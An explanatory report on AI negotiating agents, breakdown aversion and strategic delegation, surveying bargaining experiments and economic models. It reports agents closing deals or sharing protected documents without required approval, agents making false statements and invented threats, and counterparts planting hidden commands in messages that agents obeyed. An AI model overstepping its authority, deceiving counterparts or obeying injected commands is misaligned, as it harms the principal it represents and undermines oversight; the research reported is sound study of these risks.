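Secrecy can survive if agents lose enough by proving their design. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that complete unravelling, where every type reveals itself, fails only if disclosure would leave some parties worse off than being taken for the worst type. In the example, if an agent loses 12 percent of the pie by proving its design, the two toughest kinds still reveal themselves, but the other three stay silent and get 20 percent each. The softest agents gain from this, and the third-toughest kind loses. Reliable tests of an AI's attitude to risk would remove this protection if agents lost little by taking them.

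Secrecy also makes it harder to find good deals. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) points out that negotiators withhold their interests to avoid exploitation, although disclosing them could reveal ways for both sides to gain. An agent should therefore hide its attitude to breakdown but not hide, for example, that its principal cares more about the delivery date than the price.

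### Refusing threats but not hard bargains

A designer could let an agent concede in ordinary bargaining but make it refuse any threat. Unlike secrecy, this defence works only if counterparts know about it, so the designer would also publish the policy. The firm with the baseless lawsuit would then have no reason to approach the agent.

Threats are hard to recognise. A supplier that says it will leave unless it gets $1,000 more may have a better customer, or it may be bluffing. One test is whether the supplier would still leave if it knew that the agent never gave way. To apply the test, the agent has to estimate what the supplier would gain elsewhere, which the supplier wants to hide.

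Suppose the contract is worth $10,000 to the principal at the current price. Paying the extra $1,000 leaves $9,000. Refusing keeps the full $10,000 if the supplier is bluffing but loses everything if it is not, so a risk-neutral agent should refuse only if the chance that the supplier will walk away is below 10 percent. A disagreement penalty of $10,000 lowers that threshold to 5 percent. An agent that refuses every ultimatum on principle avoids this calculation, but it will lose some suppliers who had a better offer elsewhere.

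Extreme toughness defeats the purpose of negotiating. In 97 percent of scenarios in Liu's tests, the counterpart walked away from a rule-based agent that never conceded. Even a policy of standing firm only against real threats is somewhat risky, because a counterpart may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may carry out its threat to protect its reputation. If the threat is war, one such counterpart could be enough to cause it. A surrogate goal, like those that *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives language models, would instead redirect threats towards something the principal does not care about.

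### Refusing at random

An agent does not have to refuse every threat to make threats unprofitable. If a counterpart demands D and would lose c by carrying out its threat, it loses money on average when the agent refuses with a probability above

D / (D + c).

For the lawsuit, D is $10,000 and c is $40,000, so refusing slightly more than 20 percent of the time is enough. If suing cost the firm only $1,000, the agent would have to refuse about 91 percent of the time. Random refusal is therefore most useful against threats that would hurt the counterpart badly to carry out.

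The agent's choices must also be truly unpredictable. A counterpart that could simulate the agent exactly would make threats only when the agent was about to yield. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers agents for which simulation reveals the odds of each choice but not which one the agent will make. Knowing such an agent's odds of yielding should discourage the counterpart from threatening it at all.

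If the firm threatens anyway and is certain to sue after a refusal, the principal faces a 20 percent chance of a lawsuit, which an agent with a 5 percent breakdown cap could not accept. Such an agent could use random refusal against this kind of threat only if suing would cost the firm more than 19 times its demand, which in this case is more than $190,000.

### Calling in a human

A principal can also require the agent to refer unusual demands to a person. An agent without authority to pay $10,000 cannot give in to a demand for it, however averse it is to breakdown. In Liu's tests, the agent could ask its simulated principal for approval, which used up one turn. The best rule-based agent did so whenever its instructions required it, but the language models made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations.

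Software can enforce the rule. For one model, Liu added code that blocked binding steps without approval, and this removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. But the code did not inspect messages, so the agent could still reveal its principal's limit.

A counterpart that knows the dollar threshold above which the agent must get human approval can keep each demand just below it. If the threshold is $1,000, twenty demands for $990 each would bring in $19,800 without a human seeing any of them. The principal can prevent this by applying the threshold to the running total for each counterpart, though a firm may be able to get around that by using several names.

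Referral also takes time. If each hour of waiting carries a 1 percent risk of breakdown, waiting ten hours for an answer carries a risk of almost 10 percent, nearly twice what a 5 percent cap would allow. A counterpart could exploit this by making its threat at night or setting a deadline too short for a reply. The designer must therefore decide what the agent does when nobody answers. If it gives in, counterparts will learn to set short deadlines, and if it refuses, the principal bears the risk of breakdown that the agent was supposed to avoid.

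## What do experiments with AI negotiators show?

Bargaining theory predicts that an agent that concedes easily gets a smaller share, while one that holds out reaches agreement less often. Researchers can now test both predictions cheaply by having AI agents bargain thousands of times. The agents are competent enough for the results to matter. *PieArena* (2026), which collected 167 human sessions at an elite business school and over 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents, reports that frontier agents negotiate at the level of MBA students.

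Soft agents get a smaller share in several of these experiments. The evidence on breakdowns is harder to interpret, because agents that differ in toughness usually differ in skill too, and a skilled agent can get a larger share and also close more deals.

### Strong models get more money and more deals

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran a tournament at Yale among five frontier models. Every model played as both buyer and seller against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and neither knew whether the two limits made a deal possible. The agents could chat freely but made binding offers through separate commands, so the researchers could calculate shares and deal rates without interpreting the conversation.

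The model with the largest share also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost, then came down far enough to reach a deal. This can work when the seller is unsure of the buyer's limit. Suppose the seller's cost is $40 and the buyer's limit is either $100 or $60. If the seller opens at $55, it can sell to either buyer but earns only $15. If it opens at $90 and never moves, it loses the $60 buyer. If it opens at $90 and comes down in steps to $55, it may sell to the $100 buyer at a high price and can still sell to the $60 buyer. Economists call this price discrimination. It fails against a buyer patient enough to wait for the last step, and patience was also associated with success in the tournament.

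A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share of any buyer and had the lowest deal rate. The low deal rate is odd because conceding is supposed to prevent breakdowns. Perhaps a buyer that quickly reaches its limit has nothing left to offer when the seller still expects concessions. Or the cautious model may have been a poor negotiator. A tournament between different models cannot show which explanation is right.

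Bergemann and colleagues also observe that frontier models accept deals that lose them money and fail to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. They attribute this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. The effect resembles that of a disagreement penalty, though no designer chose to impose one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage for the stronger model with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, with no human involvement once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run that determined who got what, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5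 instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the mean price, which was $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, barely noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus and Haiku deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal whose agent is too soft may be just as unaware of what it is losing.

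The advantage of having a stronger agent is smaller in some markets. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched.

### Changing one model's toughness

The trade-off between share and breakdown is clearer when researchers change how a single model behaves. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled their bargaining share but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier opponent then brought the deal rate back up but removed some of the extra share.

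The second stage went too far because the researchers' scoring didn't distinguish sensible refusals from foolish acceptances, so the model learned to close deals, including some it should have refused. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals that lose money, which would work much like the floor that a breakdown-averse agent needs. Their result is the nearest thing to a controlled test of the theory, and both share and deal rate moved in the predicted directions. But the researchers didn't design either stage to change the model's attitude to breakdown, and in each stage the model also learned other things, such as how to handle one particular opponent.

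For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The paper treats warmth and dominance as separate traits, so an agent can have both or neither. A warm agent is friendly and trustworthy, and a dominant one is assertive and competitive.

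MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warm agents did better than aggressive ones, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often. Rasmusen's model of toughness also predicts that tougher negotiators get a larger share of each deal but make fewer deals.

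An agent can be warm and still refuse a bad price, so warmth is different from breakdown aversion. If rudeness causes some of the breakdowns, a friendlier manner could prevent them without conceding any money. The finding therefore gives designers a reason to try warmth before breakdown aversion. The competition cannot prove that warmth prevents breakdowns, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

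### When a tough demand ends the talks

The number of deals lost to tough demands depends partly on whether the agents can revise them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models both in an auction that allowed no revision and in bargaining that did.

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least the asking price. Some agents knew only how the other traders ranked, while others knew everyone's exact values and costs. Sellers with the exact figures set higher markups over their costs with every model, and buyers with the exact figures bid less with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

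When agents knew the exact figures rather than only the rankings, many pairs missed trades that would have benefited both. The share of possible gains they realised fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7, but only from 93.6 to 92.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Markets that mixed two models also did worse with exact figures.

In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers and replying. With up to six messages, two Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal 80 percent of the time when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and every time when they knew each other's limits. But the deals became very lopsided when they knew the limits. On a scale where an even split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0, the average fell from 0.89 to 0.17. If all the deals in each condition had been split the same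 way, that would be a change from a 67–33 split to about 96–4.

With four messages, GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Its breakdown rate fell from 30 to about 7 percent, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. This is still an improvement for a principal whose agent is equally likely to be on either side, though not for one whose agent is always on the losing side. Whatever one agent loses in a deal the other gains, so the average share per negotiation rises from 35 to about 47 percent of the pie (calculated here, not reported by Erdogan and colleagues).

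GPT-5.1 sometimes used brinkmanship. In a six-message negotiation, the side that receives an offer in the fifth message can only accept it or end the talks. GPT-5.1 made such an offer in 56.7 percent of negotiations when the agents knew each other's limits, compared with 16.7 percent when they knew only that a deal was possible. In about three-quarters of those offers, it demanded a larger share than in its previous proposal.

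The two-message game, with one offer and one reply, is the extreme case. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they replied to one. This shows how little a counterpart may need to offer an agent whose refusal would end the negotiation. It is not evidence of unusual fear of breakdown, because a risk-neutral agent would also accept a tiny gain over none.

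In Liu's benchmark, the counterpart almost always walked away from the agent that never conceded, largely because Liu had programmed it to leave after two consecutive proposals far beyond anything it could accept, starting from the fifth turn. A more patient counterpart would have produced fewer breakdowns. An agent that accepted the first offer also failed, breaking its principal's limit in 99 percent of scenarios.

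### Concessions that win nothing in return

A soft agent may concede for reasons unrelated to breakdown. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

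When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's result improved sharply and the seller's got worse. In its written reasoning, the seller often identified early on what the buyer wanted. It then moved towards those wishes without asking for much of what it valued itself. Telling the agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

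Such an agent gives up value even when the negotiation involves no threat. If a designer then adds breakdown aversion, the total loss could exceed the theoretical estimates, which are calculated for an agent that otherwise bargains well. A principal that sees only the agent's low share could not tell how much of the loss came from the added aversion and how much from the agent's existing tendency to give up value.

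In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that language models conceded readily. They had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour, privately valued some colours more than others, and could propose three trades. They then replayed the same games with groups of agents based on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents. These are programs that infer what other players value from the trades those players accept and reject, then propose the trade that should earn the most on average.

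| Players | Typical proposals | Share of the best possible total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | Self-interested, often rejected | up to 80% |
| GPT-4o agents | Conservative, usually accepted | 62% |
| People | Closer to an even exchange, rejected more often than GPT-4o's | 59% |

The figures for GPT-4o and people come from the version with three colours. In this game, a rejection used up only one of nine proposals and nobody could walk out, so players did not face the risk that a breakdown-averse agent tries to avoid. In the table, aggressive proposals seem to work well under these conditions, even when others often reject them.

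The experiment also can't show whether soft agents lose to tough ones, because Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. When a GPT-4o agent made a generous offer, the benefit went to another GPT-4o agent and so stayed within the group. If the opponent had been a Bayesian agent or a hard-headed person, the benefit would have gone to the other side. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain harder.

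A counterpart can also get concessions by means that have little to do with bargaining. Liu gave the counterpart seven tactics, including false urgency, invented rules and commands to the agent hidden in an ordinary message. The hidden commands were the most effective tactic on average, though not for 9 of the 17 models. Agents obeyed them in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained them, depending on the model. Making an agent less averse to breakdown would not protect its principal if the agent obeys such commands.

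### Can instructions make an agent bolder?

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, how much it sold for or how much a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the remaining difference was not significant.

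This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. The participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted. Setting a high asking price is also one of the main ways to bargain hard, so removing its effect removes part of the effect of bargaining hard. The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

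The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was better designed to answer this question. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and their agents then traded the books. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model mattered more than the instructions.

Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one. The benefit to the other principals would not appear in their own principal's result.

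Advice during a negotiation may change an agent's behavior more than instructions at the start. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a written description of their user's wishes with agents that could consult a simulated user. The study covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In each game, the same model represented both sides, and at most one side had a user to consult.

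Giving a side a user raised its payout by 13.7 percent on average. The gain was 35.8 percent when the agents haggled over the price of one good and 25.9 percent when they split $100. It disappeared in two games where the agents divided several kinds of goods and needed to find trades that suited both sides. It also varied by model, from 19.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

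The gains depended on the users' advice. A user that sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain, and one that gave advice only before the talks brought a gain of 7.0 percent. Agents with users also made more extreme opening demands on average, and more extreme openings were associated with higher payouts. Negotiations that ran out of time paid nothing, so a user who caused more breakdowns would have lost money on them.

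The agents with users also made more false statements. One threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none. Misconduct towards counterparts, including such bluffs, roughly doubled when an agent had a user. This misconduct did not correlate with payouts, so a user should not expect to gain from invented threats of breakdown.

Opening offers seem to matter in almost every setting. In the car negotiations, the final deal depended much more on the first price that either side named than on what the two sides valued. The best model in the Yale tournament opened high and then conceded. A breakdown-averse agent could do the same, because it can ask for a lot at the start and still concede later to avoid a breakdown. The risk that a high opening itself causes a breakdown would depend on the counterpart.

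There is also some doubt about whether agents respond to the danger of breakdown at all. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four of OpenAI's smaller models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. In one task, a buyer who valued a house at $235,000 negotiated with a seller who valued it at $225,000, and each model played both sides 100 times. The study also included six situations in which one side had more power.

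*LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adjusted to the situation, while the models started from the extremes of the possible range and settled at fixed points regardless of their leverage. Such a model might bargain the same way even after its designer told it that breakdown would be ruinous. Larger and newer models may behave differently, so a designer would have to check whether a written warning works before relying on it.

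### Brinkmanship in simulated crises

Most of these experiments involve small sums, but Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, where the worst outcome destroys far more than the prize is worth. It tests whether models keep the habits they showed in an earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros. In each round of that game, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

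The tournament covered nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne found striking parallels between this behavior and how models acted in the simulated nuclear crises, although the tournament had used an older generation of models.

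If such habits persist across settings and generations, a counterpart could learn a lot about an agent just by knowing which company built its model. A developer also could not assume that the agent would become more careful on its own when the stakes rose.

Models may also be less cautious in a crisis than in a sale. *AI Arms and Influence* describes a 2024 experiment that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the framing of the scenario had a large effect. A model that gives away a few dollars in a car sale may therefore still escalate a military dispute. These findings are consistent, since one concerns price and the other concerns threats, and they suggest that softness is not a single trait.

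### A direct test of breakdown aversion

None of these experiments varies breakdown aversion itself and measures both the bargaining share and the breakdown rate. The table lists what the main ones changed.

| Study | What the researchers varied | How they measured gains | How they measured failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues, tournament | Model | Share of gains | Deal rate |
| Bergemann and colleagues, training | Training method | Share of gains | Deal rate |
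| *Advancing AI Negotiations* | Prompts written by entrants | Terms of the deal | Impasses |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Model; users chose the instructions | Price | Whether an item sold |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Information | Balance of the split and total gains | Agreement rate and completed trades |
| Qian and colleagues | Kind of player | Total gain of the group | Rejected proposals |
| Pan and colleagues | Involvement of a user | Payout | No deal pays zero |

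Tests of trained risk aversion have mostly used choices between gambles, and research on surrogate goals is about redirecting threats, so neither fills the gap. Filling it would not be difficult or expensive.

The test would use the same model for every agent to keep skill roughly constant. One version would be risk-neutral, and the others would each have square-root utility, a disagreement penalty or a breakdown cap. Because written instructions may have little effect, the researchers would also train some versions and control others with code, such as by blocking any refusal that exceeded the cap.

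Experimenters would first have to confirm that the designs worked. They could offer each agent a choice between conceding and a stated risk of breakdown, then compare its answers with the acceptable risk its design implies, calculated earlier for the dispute where each side demands $60 of $100. If an agent failed this check, its later results could not be used to test the theory. If it passed but then ignored the same risk during a conversation, that would be a useful finding.

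Testing an AI negotiator's aversion to breakdown requires negotiations with a real chance of failure. In some experiments, such as the contract negotiations mentioned earlier, language models agree so readily that there are hardly any breakdowns to prevent. Experimenters could create a risk of breakdown by having a computer end the talks with a known probability, say 5 percent, after each refusal. An agent that refuses three times would then face a total breakdown risk of about 14 percent.

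The more negotiations the test includes, the smaller the difference it can detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), it would need about 135 negotiations per design to detect a fall in breakdowns from 10 to 2 percent, and about 3,200 to detect a fall from 10 to 8 percent. A principal needs to know which reduction is closer to the true one, because the break-even loss calculated earlier was more than five times as high for the smaller reduction.

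Each design should face several opponents. A scripted, risk-neutral program could play with and without knowledge of the agent's design, and the difference in results would show how much the agent gains by keeping its design secret. Human opponents would show whether real bargainers push as hard as the theory predicts. The researchers would also need to fix the opening demand in some negotiations, because otherwise a cautious agent might get a smaller share only because it happened to open low.

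In the last part, the same counterpart would negotiate with the same agent many times. A soft agent might seem to give up little in the first few negotiations, before the counterpart learned how far it could push. By the fiftieth, the agent's share could be much lower, or the counterpart might have begun to make threats it would never have tried on a tougher agent.

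## Left to themselves, would principals choose ever bolder agents?

A principal whose cautious agent keeps settling for a third of the money can replace it with a bolder one, and the other principal can do the same. Economists call it strategic delegation when each principal picks an agent based on how the two agents will then bargain. If each principal gains by choosing a bolder agent whatever the other does, both could keep switching to more risk-tolerant agents.

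When principals compete to choose bolder agents, the damage depends on whether boldness makes breakdown more likely. The calculations below are worked examples, except for results attributed to a source.

### Choosing an agent under the Nash solution

Suppose both principals want as much money as possible on average, and the Nash solution sets the split once each side knows both agents' attitudes. A's agent values a share x at x^a, and B's agent values the rest at (1 − x)^b. An exponent of 1 makes an agent risk-neutral, and a lower exponent makes it more cautious. The Nash solution maximises x^a × (1 − x)^b, which gives A's side

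x = a / (a + b).

Raising a increases this share whatever b is. The table shows what the principals get from $100.

| | B's agent has exponent 1/2 | B's agent has exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent has exponent 1/2** | A $50, B $50 | A $33, B $67 |
| **A's agent has exponent 1** | A $67, B $33 | A $50, B $50 |

A's principal gets about $17 more from the risk-neutral agent whichever agent B's principal picks, and the same is true for B's principal. Both therefore choose risk-neutral agents and end up with the same even split that two cautious agents would have given them.

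Yakar Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) studied parties who can report any concave utility function and then receive the Nash solution for their reports. Choosing an agent's attitude to risk amounts to choosing such a report. According to the summary in Gómez's *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003), each party's best choice, whatever the other reports, is the least risk-averse function allowed (a dominant strategy). When the parties are dividing a single good, both report that they are risk-neutral and they split it equally.

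Sending a risk-neutral agent helps a principal that really is cautious. With square-root utility, the principal would get $33 if it bargained in person against a risk-neutral counterpart, but it gets $50 by sending the agent. The counterpart cannot respond by being bolder, because it is already as bold as the rules allow.

Gómez questions those rules. A party willing to misreport its attitude to risk has no reason to stop at risk neutrality, and could claim to enjoy gambling. He therefore allows such claims, and assumes that when the two reports combined are too bold for the Nash solution to apply, a coin toss decides which side gets everything. Neither party then has a dominant strategy, and a party that can commit first has an advantage.

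For example, if B's agent has square-root utility, A's principal gets $67 by sending a risk-neutral agent but $75 by sending one that likes gambles and values a share x at 1 − √(1 − x). How large a share a principal can claim this way depends on the principals' own attitudes to the coin toss. Two principals with square-root utility would each accept as little as $25 instead of the toss, so any split between 25–75 and 75–25 can be an equilibrium. Two risk-neutral principals would each insist on at least $50, so they can only agree on an even split.

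### Several goods

Negotiations often cover more than one good, and an agent can then misreport what its principal wants as well as its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs notes that no dominant strategy then exists. But the results can still be good. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) showed that one possible equilibrium is the division the parties would reach by trading in a competitive market with equal budgets.

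Suppose two firms, A and B, are dividing a building's floor space and parking. A values all the floor space at 3 and all the parking at 1, while B's values are the reverse. In one equilibrium, both firms' agents claim to value the two goods equally, hiding their firms' real preferences. Many divisions are then equally good by the reported values, and the agents can settle on the one that gives A the floor space and B the parking. Each firm gets 3 of a possible 4, as it would if both had the same budget and the two goods had the same price.

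Kıbrıs extends the result to parties who bring their own goods to the bargaining and to groups deciding how to pay for a public project. He warns that misreporting can lead to deals that could be changed to benefit everyone. So with several goods, principals can lose value because their agents hide what they want, even if no agent is especially bold.

When there is a single good to divide and the principals care only about how much money they get on average, the race to choose bolder agents wastes nothing. The parties always either agree or toss a coin for the whole sum, so boldness just moves money from one side to the other. It does harm only if it also causes breakdowns.

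### When boldness causes breakdowns

It does in Rasmusen's model of toughness. In the simplest version, the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two sides' toughness, and each side's share of a deal is its own toughness divided by that sum. Each agent chooses its toughness to suit its own attitude to risk. The table gives the principals' average payoffs from bargaining over $100, counting a breakdown as zero.

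| A's exponent | B's exponent | Chance of breakdown | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 33% | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 41% | $34.31 | $24.26 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 41% | $24.26 | $34.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | $25.00 | $25.00 |

A principal gains 98 cents by choosing a risk-neutral agent over a cautious one if the other side's agent is cautious, and 74 cents if it is risk-neutral. So both principals choose risk-neutral agents, and each ends up $8.33 worse off than if both had kept cautious ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a limit on both agents could help both principals.

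In this model, principals choose bolder agents only up to risk neutrality. An agent with an exponent above 1 would win a still larger share of each deal, but its principal would lose more from the extra breakdowns than it gained from the larger share. Even so, principals would all be better off if they all chose less bold agents.

Such a race can happen without anyone planning it. If principals copy whichever agents have earned the most, successful attitudes will spread. Economists model this as evolution in a population of bargainers who meet at random, with more profitable traits becoming more common. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that a bias towards toughness can survive this process. When opponents can see how tough a bargainer is, they adjust their behaviour, which can raise the tough bargainer's real payoff. For an important class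 of bargaining procedures, the population settles at a moderate degree of toughness. This agrees with the table in one respect, since both models have a point beyond which more boldness brings no further gain.

A moderate population can still waste a lot. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, studied disputes that can end in war and found that "irrationally" tough parties win better bargains but also fight more. The biases that evolve in their model inevitably lead to conflict. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behaviour can survive in a two-stage game of competing demands even when it wastes almost everything there is to share.

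Konrad and Morath (2016) found a similar pattern with take-it-or-leave-it offers. In an evolutionarily stable population, one that a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot displace, recipients reject some offers that would make them better off. Those making the offers may become more generous in response, but trade is still less likely than in the standard equilibrium.

There is a little evidence from language models, though not from bargaining. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) let aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies compete in a social dilemma, where selfish behaviour benefits the individual but hurts the group. More successful strategies were more likely to be copied. With GPT-4o and the default prompt, about two-thirds of the simulations that began with eight aggressive players out of twelve ended with only aggressive ones. Chance alone would produce the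 same share, so selection did not favour aggression in those runs. Adding noise to the game generally made aggressive outcomes much more common. Real negotiations are noisy too, but this result comes from a different game and a 2024 model, so it is weak support for a prediction about negotiators.

Delegation can also hurt principals when their agents care too little about the deal. In *Delegation and Threat in bargaining* (Segendorff, 1996), two principals send agents to negotiate how much each side will contribute to something that benefits both. Both principals choose agents whose preferences differ from their own, and at least one principal ends up worse off than if they had bargained in person. When the agents also decide what their own side will contribute after a breakdown, both principals do worse than when the agents lack that authority, and possibly worse than with no negotiation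 at all. A later version, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, lets the principals decide how much authority to give. They give full authority to agents with relatively little interest in the shared good. An AI agent that could start a lawsuit or cancel a contract after failed talks would have this kind of authority.

Even principals who intend to reach a deal may cause a breakdown by giving unclear instructions. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, Burtraw (1993) added such errors to the Nash model and found that agents sometimes fail to agree and need a fallback such as arbitration. The errors also weaken, but don't eliminate, the effect of risk aversion on the split. A written prompt to a language model is also an imperfect instruction, so the guaranteed agreement in the Kannai and Crawford–Varian result is unlikely to hold in practice.

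### Visible and hidden attitudes

The Nash calculation assumes that the counterpart knows how bold the agent is. A principal that secretly hires a bold agent may gain nothing, because the counterpart has no reason to offer more.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if everyone can see the contracts between principals and agents, delegation can turn any Pareto optimal outcome (one that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other) into the only equilibrium. Visibility can therefore support cooperation as well as a race toward bolder agents. For instance, an AI agent could follow a public policy of bargaining softly with cautious agents and hard with bold ones. In the example with breakdowns, the average for a principal that switched to a bold agent would then fall from $33 to $25.

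Hidden contracts are much weaker commitments. Suppose a principal announces that its agent will refuse anything below $60, but the counterpart can't check. The principal would do better to tell the agent privately to take $40 if that is the final offer, since $40 is better than no deal. The counterpart can work this out and offer $40. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts cannot commit a principal if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to act in the principal's interest, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

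Katz added that these conditions usually fail. A contract written only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent to bargain in a certain way. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to be harmless may also make it more risk-averse, as Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found, and a principal that uses the model is stuck with that caution.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found a further exception, in which the counterpart can see that there is an agent but can't see the agent's contract. In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which pays the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which pays the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts the low offer. But the responder could hire an agent and pay it only for rejecting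 a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who knew this would make the high offer.

If the proposer cannot see the contract, the high offer is worth making only when the chance of facing such a tough agent is at least 80 percent. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should believe the chance is that high, because nobody would pay for an agent just to accept $1. This argument is weaker for AI agents. People may use them because they are cheap and save time, so using one is poor evidence of a tough contract. The argument also depends on the principal being unable to change the contract once bargaining begins, but an AI agent's principal may be able to rewrite its instructions in seconds.

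Secrecy does not remove the incentive to replace an overly cautious agent, though. In the example with breakdowns, suppose each side expects the other to use an agent with an exponent of 1/2, and A's principal secretly switches to a risk-neutral one. Its average rises from $33.33 to $35.02, which is more than the $34.31 it would get by switching openly, because B's agent does not respond by becoming tougher. Secrecy does remove the benefit of sending an agent bolder than its principal, but a risk-neutral principal wants a risk-neutral agent whether or not the switch is secret.

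### Which case do AI agents resemble?

An AI agent's attitude depends partly on its model, which counterparts can learn about from published specifications and tests on the same base model, and partly on its principal's private instructions, which they can't see. In Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices while aggressive instructions had no clear effect, which suggests that the model may matter more. If the instructions mattered more, counterparts would have little basis for judging the agent's attitude.

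A principal could therefore commit itself by choosing a well-known model. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies people who choose between a constrained and an unconstrained AI when others can see the choice. Choosing the constrained AI is a commitment because the user cannot appear committed while keeping the option to defect. A model known for walking away from poor offers would commit its user to toughness in the same way. The race toward bolder agents might then be mainly between developers, who would compete to sell the model that gets customers the best terms, and a customer's prompt would matter less.

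Principals could still try to work around a cautious model by misinforming it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) shows how this can help or backfire, using the example of an AI that avoids humour in emails unless the user wants it strongly enough. A user can get a funny email by exaggerating how much they like humour. But if the AI could also have written an email that was both funny and professional, exaggerating may get the user a worse email than an honest request would have.

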